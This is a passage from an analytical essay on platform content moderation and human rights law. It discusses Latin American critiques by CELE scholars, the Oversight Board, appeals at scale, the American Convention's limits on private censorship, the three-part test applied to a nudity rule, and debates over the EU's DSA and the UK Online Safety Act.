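They argue that the bias is easier to see from Latin America because the region's human rights standards protect more speech. The Inter-American Commission's position on hate speech is close to the US Supreme Court's. It holds that a state may restrict inflammatory speech only if the speech is linked to violence or incites imminent lawless action. European law allows wider restrictions, and the platforms' rules are generally closer to it. The Inter-American Court also gives political speech special protection.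 A platform may therefore remove a Latin American user's post that her own country's courts would have protected.

Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte want the profession to adopt freedom and pluralism as goals and to give companies' human rights staff more say. They cite the Oversight Board as a flawed attempt to bridge the gap, with limits on what it can enforce. They accept that more harm will probably follow. Users would get better tools for blocking and muting people, and ordinary law would deal with abuse and harassment.

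The Board has so far done little bridging in Latin America. *Gobernanza de Meta*, a study of the company's policies from 2018 to 2025, found that few of the Board's cases came from the region, particularly on election disinformation, and that the Board's role and the company's policy-making were poorly aligned. Researchers have trouble checking even the measures that companies announce. According to Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, CELE examined 61 of the platforms' main measures against disinformation and found at least 28 whose implementation in Latin America it could not verify.

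One of the Board's cases from the region also complicates the argument. In Peru, a member of La Resistencia, a group that targets journalists and activists, shared a picture of a human rights defender altered to show blood running down her face. Meta left it up, but the Board overturned that decision in May 2025, according to a summary reproduced in *META Oversight Board overturns decision re Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) on the Human Rights Defenders blog. Here an appeal to human rights led to less speech. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte could answer that Inter-American law does not protect veiled threats, but the case shows that a company can also fail Latin American users by removing too little.

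Figures from Spain suggest the same. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Spanish Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 70 per cent of cases where they had left up content reported as hate speech, and in 65 per cent of cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods and services. People bring a case when they think the platform was wrong, so these are not error rates for moderation as a whole. The Centre also judges hate speech in a European setting, and a body applying Inter-American standards might have sided with the platforms more often. Still, the platforms wrongly left up some content and wrongly removed other content. A general preference for safety explains only the wrongful removals, whereas haste and poor knowledge of local context could explain both kinds of mistake.

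### Appeals against millions of decisions

All these remedies depend on someone complaining, which seems to be their greatest weakness. If a platform makes ten million moderation decisions a day and gets 99 per cent of them right, it still makes 100,000 mistakes. If one wronged user in fifty appeals, and reviewers correct all of those mistakes, 98,000 remain. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since they have to notice the decision, understand it and have time to fight it. And restoring one woman's post doesn't stop the software from misclassifying the same Argentine insult again.

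Del Campo recognized the problem of scale in 2019 and proposed letting one ruling decide many cases. This works well for nearly identical posts, such as copies of the same photograph, but less well for posts that use the word "rat". The word can be a joke in one post and a threat in another, so someone still has to read each one.

A single appeal can expose a fault in the whole system. In 2021 the Oversight Board considered an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Facebook had removed as support for a dangerous individual. An internal instruction allowed users to discuss the conditions in which such people were held, but it had become hard for moderators to find, and the one who reviewed this post had no access to it. The problem went unnoticed for about three years, and Facebook learned of it only because this user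 appealed. The company could then correct it for everyone, but platforms can't rely on users' appeals to reveal every such fault.

It is harder to establish whether the Board's advice changes Meta's software. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's systems, so Neubauer (2026), in *Justicia privatizada y gobernanza algorítmica*, compares the Board's recommendations with Meta's replies. This comparison can show what Meta agreed to do, but not how its software treated posts afterwards.

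CELE has become wary of relying on procedure, and warns of "procedural fetishism" in *Private Actors with Quasi-State Power?* (2026), its account of a May 2026 conference in Freiburg. A company could give the woman a prompt notice, full reasons and a careful appeal, and still remove her post under a rule that should not cover it. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte's narrower idea of safety would help more in such a case than another level of review, because a company that prohibits less makes fewer decisions that it can get wrong. However, people who receive abuse would have to do more of the blocking themselves.

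Neither approach reveals how often the software is wrong about users who never appeal. Del Campo has asked companies to publish figures on removals, but the number of posts a company removed does not show how many it should have kept. To find out, the company would have to have people who know the language and the country review a random sample of automated decisions, including uncontested ones, and publish how many the reviewers would reverse.

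## How far human rights law can limit a platform's own rules

If a platform's rule forbids too much, a fair appeal does not help a user whose post breaks it. In 2017 Del Campo argued that human rights law could also limit the rules themselves, and that in the Americas it would do so through the state. By 2026 she and three colleagues were at least as worried about how states regulate platforms.

### The argument from the American Convention

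In CELE's 2017 submission to the UN rapporteur, Del Campo begins with the ban on prior censorship in Article 13 of the American Convention. She relies heavily on Advisory Opinion OC-5/85, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 1985 opinion on laws requiring journalists to join a professional association. The court held that expression and dissemination are inseparable, so restricting the spread of an idea directly limits the right to express it. On that view, deleting someone's post restricts their speech even if they can still say the same thing in the street.

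Article 13(3) of the American Convention prohibits indirect restrictions, including the abuse of "government or private controls" over newsprint, broadcasting frequencies and equipment, and any other means that tend to impede the circulation of ideas. A private company can therefore cause the kind of restriction that the treaty forbids. The court pointed out that neither the European Convention nor the International Covenant has a comparable clause.

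Companies are not parties to the Convention, so the court read the clause together with the states' duty, under Article 1, to ensure rights. On that reading, private controls can produce a violation, and states must ensure that they do not. Del Campo adds that a state has to act when it knows of a violation and take reasonable steps to prevent one. She concludes that a state could breach the Convention by letting companies write, interpret and enforce their terms in an "arbitrary, obscure or ambiguous way". By this reasoning, the woman who called a builder a rat would have a complaint against Argentina, rather than Instagram, for failing to protect her.

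Del Campo wrote "could" because the Inter-American system had no case law on the point. She drew on Eduardo Bertoni, who had argued that states may be liable for leaving private entities the power to censor. But his two examples, the European cases *Costeja* and *Delfi*, involved removals that the state had promoted or liability rules had encouraged. These cases better support holding a state responsible for pushing companies to delete posts than for tolerating the companies' own rules.

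The comparison with newsprint is also imperfect, because whoever controls a country's newsprint can stop a newspaper from appearing, whereas if Instagram deletes a post, the user can publish it on another site. Del Campo replies, in effect, that the internet is now at least as powerful a vehicle for speech as the mass media were in 1985. That is true of the internet as a whole, but only a few platforms are so large that being excluded from one comes close to being excluded from public debate.

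She also suggests that removing a post under terms of service could count as prior censorship, even after the post has appeared, because no court has yet found the post illegal. The Convention allows almost no exceptions to its ban on prior censorship, so taken literally, this argument might require a platform to get a judge's permission to delete spam. Del Campo does not go that far. She writes that nobody has a right to use Gmail, Facebook or Twitter without accepting and following their terms, or to decide what those terms should be.

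Her recommendations therefore mostly concern arbitrariness. She says states should not press companies to adopt terms that violate free expression. They should regulate to ensure that terms are clear and that companies apply them openly, without discrimination and with due process. They should also prevent companies from excluding particular groups or ideas from debate, while leaving those companies able to do business. She also says companies should test their global rules against the most protective regional standard and adjust them by region where necessary.

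### A nudity rule under the three-part test

David Kaye went further in 2018 and asked companies to apply the three-part test to their own rules. González Mama and colleagues object that the test presupposes institutions that platforms do not have. Nudity, which they mention only as a subject on which platforms' rules differ, is a good example of the problem. Suppose a platform bans pictures of bare breasts and a hospital posts a photograph showing women how to check for lumps.

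The platform can easily meet part of the legality requirement by publishing the ban, explaining what counts as a bare breast, and giving examples from real cases, as Kaye recommended. But "law" in the treaties means a rule made through an open, constitutional process in which people can take part, and the company's staff wrote this rule and can change it at any time. In the Esperanza Gómez case, the Colombian Constitutional Court acknowledged that applying the legality requirement to platforms poses a "significant conceptual challenge".

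A state that banned the photograph would also need an aim from the treaty's list, probably public morals. The platform's real reason is more likely to be that advertisers and many users dislike nudity, and the list does not include that aim. If the platform also cited public morals, it would have to decide whose morals. Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, doubts that Silicon Valley companies can judge this for the whole world. She cites a woman in India who reported a picture of herself in a pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but her culture would not accept such behaviour, and someone had sent the picture to her family and employer to harass her.

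Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so the platform should choose the mildest measure that works. For the hospital's photograph, that might be a warning screen, an age limit or nothing. A judge could work this out for one picture, but between April and June 2020, according to Douek, Facebook took down 35.7 million posts for adult nudity, or about 390,000 a day. At that scale, the company has to decide whether it would rather lose some medical photographs or leave up some pornography. Human rights courts usually consider one speaker and one statement at a time, and give little guidance on choosing an error rate. González Mama and colleagues accept the difficulty and ask whether a platform has to satisfy the test every time it moderates.

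If the platform applies the test as strictly as a state must, its ban on adult nudity probably fails. A state would have to allow most adult nudity as speech, and a platform that had to carry all of that speech would become a very different service. If the platform relaxes the test until commercial reasons count as legitimate aims, the ban passes, but so would almost any other rule. The company could then announce that its rules meet international human rights standards without having changed them. Critics call this "bluewashing", after the blue flag of the United Nations.

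González Mama and colleagues would rather admit that a company may ban nudity for its own reasons. They argue that it should be free to moderate lawful content according to its business model, editorial judgment or ethical commitments, as YouTube does when it limits what appears on YouTube Kids. In some countries this freedom is also part of the company's own right to free expression. The US First Amendment protects corporate speech, but Douek notes that international human rights law does not extend its speech protections to corporations. She still thinks companies' interests should count for something, partly because users benefit from a choice of different kinds of platform.

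### Douek's doubts and a reply

Douek thinks companies should still consider human rights law, and that it is most useful when a government demands censorship. In 2020 Thailand's government ordered Facebook to block a million-member group that criticised the king. Facebook complied, but invoked human rights law when it said it would challenge the order.

Del Campo has more doubts about the law as a guide to a company's own rules. Her test is whether consulting the law would change the policy that a platform's lawyer adopts. She thinks that in hard cases it often would not, because treaties and court rulings allow several answers. They also contradict each other. The European Union's highest court has accepted filters that block some posts at upload, a remedy that the American Convention forbids. Del Campo's advice to follow the most protective standard would settle that conflict in favour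 of the American Convention. The advice works less well when two people's rights conflict, since the standard that best protects the author of an abusive post may be the worst for its target.

Douek also gives evidence that companies can adopt the language of human rights with little effort. Facebook published four human rights impact assessments on developing countries, which together were shorter and less thorough than one civil rights audit of its effects in the United States. In her view, their recommendations were mostly common sense.

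Di Stefano (2025), in *International human rights law in content moderation*, replies that critics such as Douek mistake general features of human rights law for special defects of its use on platforms. Open wording allows courts to apply old rights to new problems. In 2024, for example, the European Court of Human Rights derived a duty to mitigate climate change from the right to respect for private and family life. States, like companies, misuse the language of rights. Even a commitment that a company makes for show gives outsiders a standard to hold it to, which the Oversight Board has used to press Meta for changes. Di Stefano also cites *Vedanta*, a 2019 judgment in which the UK Supreme Court held that a parent company's published policies could help make it liable to people its subsidiaries harm.

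This is a good answer to the complaint that human rights law is vague, since constitutional law is also vague and few people would give it up for that reason. It is weaker against Douek's concern about who interprets the law. States had given the court in the climate case its authority, whereas the company that profits from a nudity rule usually makes both the first and the final decision on what the rule means. Di Stefano recognises the difference, but thinks that looking only at formal institutions would miss how international law is changing. Her evidence on *Vedanta* also depends on a court being willing to hold the company to its promises. Meta had had a human rights policy for almost four years when it loosened its rules in January 2025, and the policy gave critics something to cite but did not prevent the change.

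### When a law stands behind the rule

Suppose now that the platform keeps the same ban on bare breasts because a law requires it to reduce risks to children. The platform still removes the hospital's photograph, but a state has now helped to suppress a lawful picture, where before the company was making a choice about its own service. The state should have to justify its role under the three-part test. González Mama and colleagues argue that the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act let states avoid this justification, and they call the result "censorship by proxy".

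On their account, the DSA does this through two articles that apply to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health and the protection of minors. Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks, for example by changing their terms or how they enforce them. The company chooses the measure, which might be deleting posts, cutting off their advertising income or excluding them from recommendations. Neither article orders it to delete a particular lawful post, but it risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover if it does too little.

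Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez-Ugarte (2025), in *Are Risks the New Rights?*, call this "managerial co-regulation", in which the law sets open-ended standards and private companies work out what those standards require. In a companion paper, *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (2025), they apply the three-part test to the DSA itself. They argue that it fails the legality requirement because it does not define systemic risk, and nobody can say in advance what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse. That vagueness also makes it hard to identify the pressing need that would justify the duty.

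The DSA requires mitigation to be proportionate, but Del Campo and her colleagues ask whether that means proportionate to the size of the risk or to the restriction on people's rights. The auditors who check the companies' work need expertise in risk management but not in human rights. By mid-2025 Del Campo and her colleagues had seen no enforcement action against a platform for removing too much, so a cautious company would remove the hospital's photograph.

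They also argue that the European Commission has already put pressure on lawful speech. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk before Musk's broadcast conversation with Donald Trump. Breton said the Commission was monitoring the risks of content that might incite violence, hate and racism. In its election guidelines, the Commission asks platforms to act against disinformation and extremist content, whether or not it is illegal. A platform that does not follow the guidelines must prove that its own measures work equally well.

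This shows that the Commission has tried to influence how platforms treat lawful speech, but not how much lawful speech has disappeared as a result. In their first risk reports, published in November 2024, the companies mostly presented existing policies as mitigation measures. The DSA may have changed little by then, or the reports may have been too abstract to reveal what it had changed.

The legal scholar Martin Husovec has proposed what he calls a red line, under which platforms may restrict illegal posts because of their content but should use only content-neutral measures against risks from lawful posts. A limit on how often users can forward any message would be content-neutral. Del Campo and colleagues accept the line as a minimum, but want strict scrutiny of neutral measures too. They write that a state can replace car lanes with cycle lanes to discourage driving because nobody has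 a fundamental right to commute quickly by car. But people do have a right to speak and to receive information, so a state needs very good reasons to make a company design its service to discourage either.

The case against the Online Safety Act is narrower. González Mama and colleagues quote section 10(3)(b), which requires services to have systems for swiftly taking down illegal content once someone reports it. A company then has to judge quickly, without hearing the people involved, whether a post is illegal. The clause covers only illegal content, so it could lead a company to remove lawful posts by mistake, but it doesn't show that the state wants them removed. González Mama and colleagues make the same complaint about Article 9 of the DSA, where it seems weaker because a court or public authority has already issued an order.

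The four authors acknowledge that they disagree about what is most wrong with the DSA. Some object mainly to its scope, because it brings harmful but lawful speech under regulation, and others mainly to its enforcement, which lets officials obtain informally what they could not order. They do not say who holds which view. Limiting the risk categories to illegal content would satisfy the first group, but the second would still worry about private meetings between officials and companies.

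All four think that the DSA can be made compatible with human rights. *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* proposes that the Commission define systemic risk and interpret each category through existing treaties, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child for "the protection of minors". Platforms would have to explain why a measure that restricted speech less would not have worked. The Commission would publish more about its proceedings, and platforms would report state pressure as a risk in its own right, as Google and Wikimedia did in their first reports. In their submission to Irene Khan, Del Campo, Garay and Zara add that states should not serve as "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms handle under a special mechanism. They also say that no law should require platforms to treat content according to anything other than its legality.

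### The duty to protect

Many people defend these laws as the way states fulfil their duty to protect rights against private companies. González Mama and colleagues agree that states have this duty and say it requires them to legislate. But they insist that any such law must itself satisfy the three-part test, and that states cannot hand their duty over to companies.

The defence is strongest for Article 14 of the DSA, which requires platforms to apply their terms with "due regard" to users' fundamental rights. Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh (2023) write in *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* that the law has traditionally treated a platform and its user as equal parties to a contract, although the user cannot really negotiate. They conclude that Article 14 could give fundamental rights some force in that relationship, provided that regulators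 and courts tie it to established human rights standards. They also consider the risk that it will merely legitimise what platforms already do. The hospital could cite Article 14 to get its photograph restored, but the platform could cite Article 35 to justify keeping it down.

Defenders can also point out that abuse silences people. Kaye, whom Di Stefano quotes, gives the example of misogynist harassment meant to drive women out of a debate. If a state leaves the moderation of all lawful speech to companies, those women must rely on the companies for protection. This doesn't justify a duty as vague as protecting "civic discourse", but it makes a general suspicion of regulation harder to defend. Del Campo and colleagues themselves welcome the DSA's rules on complaints and appeals.

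### From 2017 to 2026

The 2017 submission already called on states not to pressure companies, and the 2026 paper still holds states responsible for ensuring rights. Both call for transparency. In the July 2025 submission, Del Campo, Garay and Zara keep the core of the earlier argument, writing that a state can breach its obligations if it fails to prevent, punish or redress private abuse. But they also say terms of service should not be equated with law.

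The position on how much freedom companies should have over lawful speech changed. In 2017 CELE suggested that removals under terms of service might be prior censorship, and wanted companies to measure their terms against human rights standards. González Mama and colleagues write that companies can block content as they see fit, and warn that applying those standards directly to companies may produce incoherent results. They ask legislators to leave companies room for their own decisions, whereas Del Campo had asked states to make companies respect free expression.

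Del Campo may not have changed her mind. She wrote the first text alone and the second with three others, who do not agree on everything. In 2017 she was also answering Kaye's questions about private rules, five years before the European Union adopted the DSA. Much of the two positions can be combined by holding that a state may require clear rules, equal treatment and a hearing, but may not tell a company which lawful posts to remove.

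Del Campo's 2017 recommendations and the 2026 paper conflict when a company excludes people openly and consistently. Suppose a large platform bans all supporters of a lawful political party, announces the rule clearly, applies it to everyone and hears every appeal. Under the 2017 recommendations, the state should intervene because the company is excluding a group from debate. Under the 2026 paper, the ban would apparently count as the company's editorial choice.
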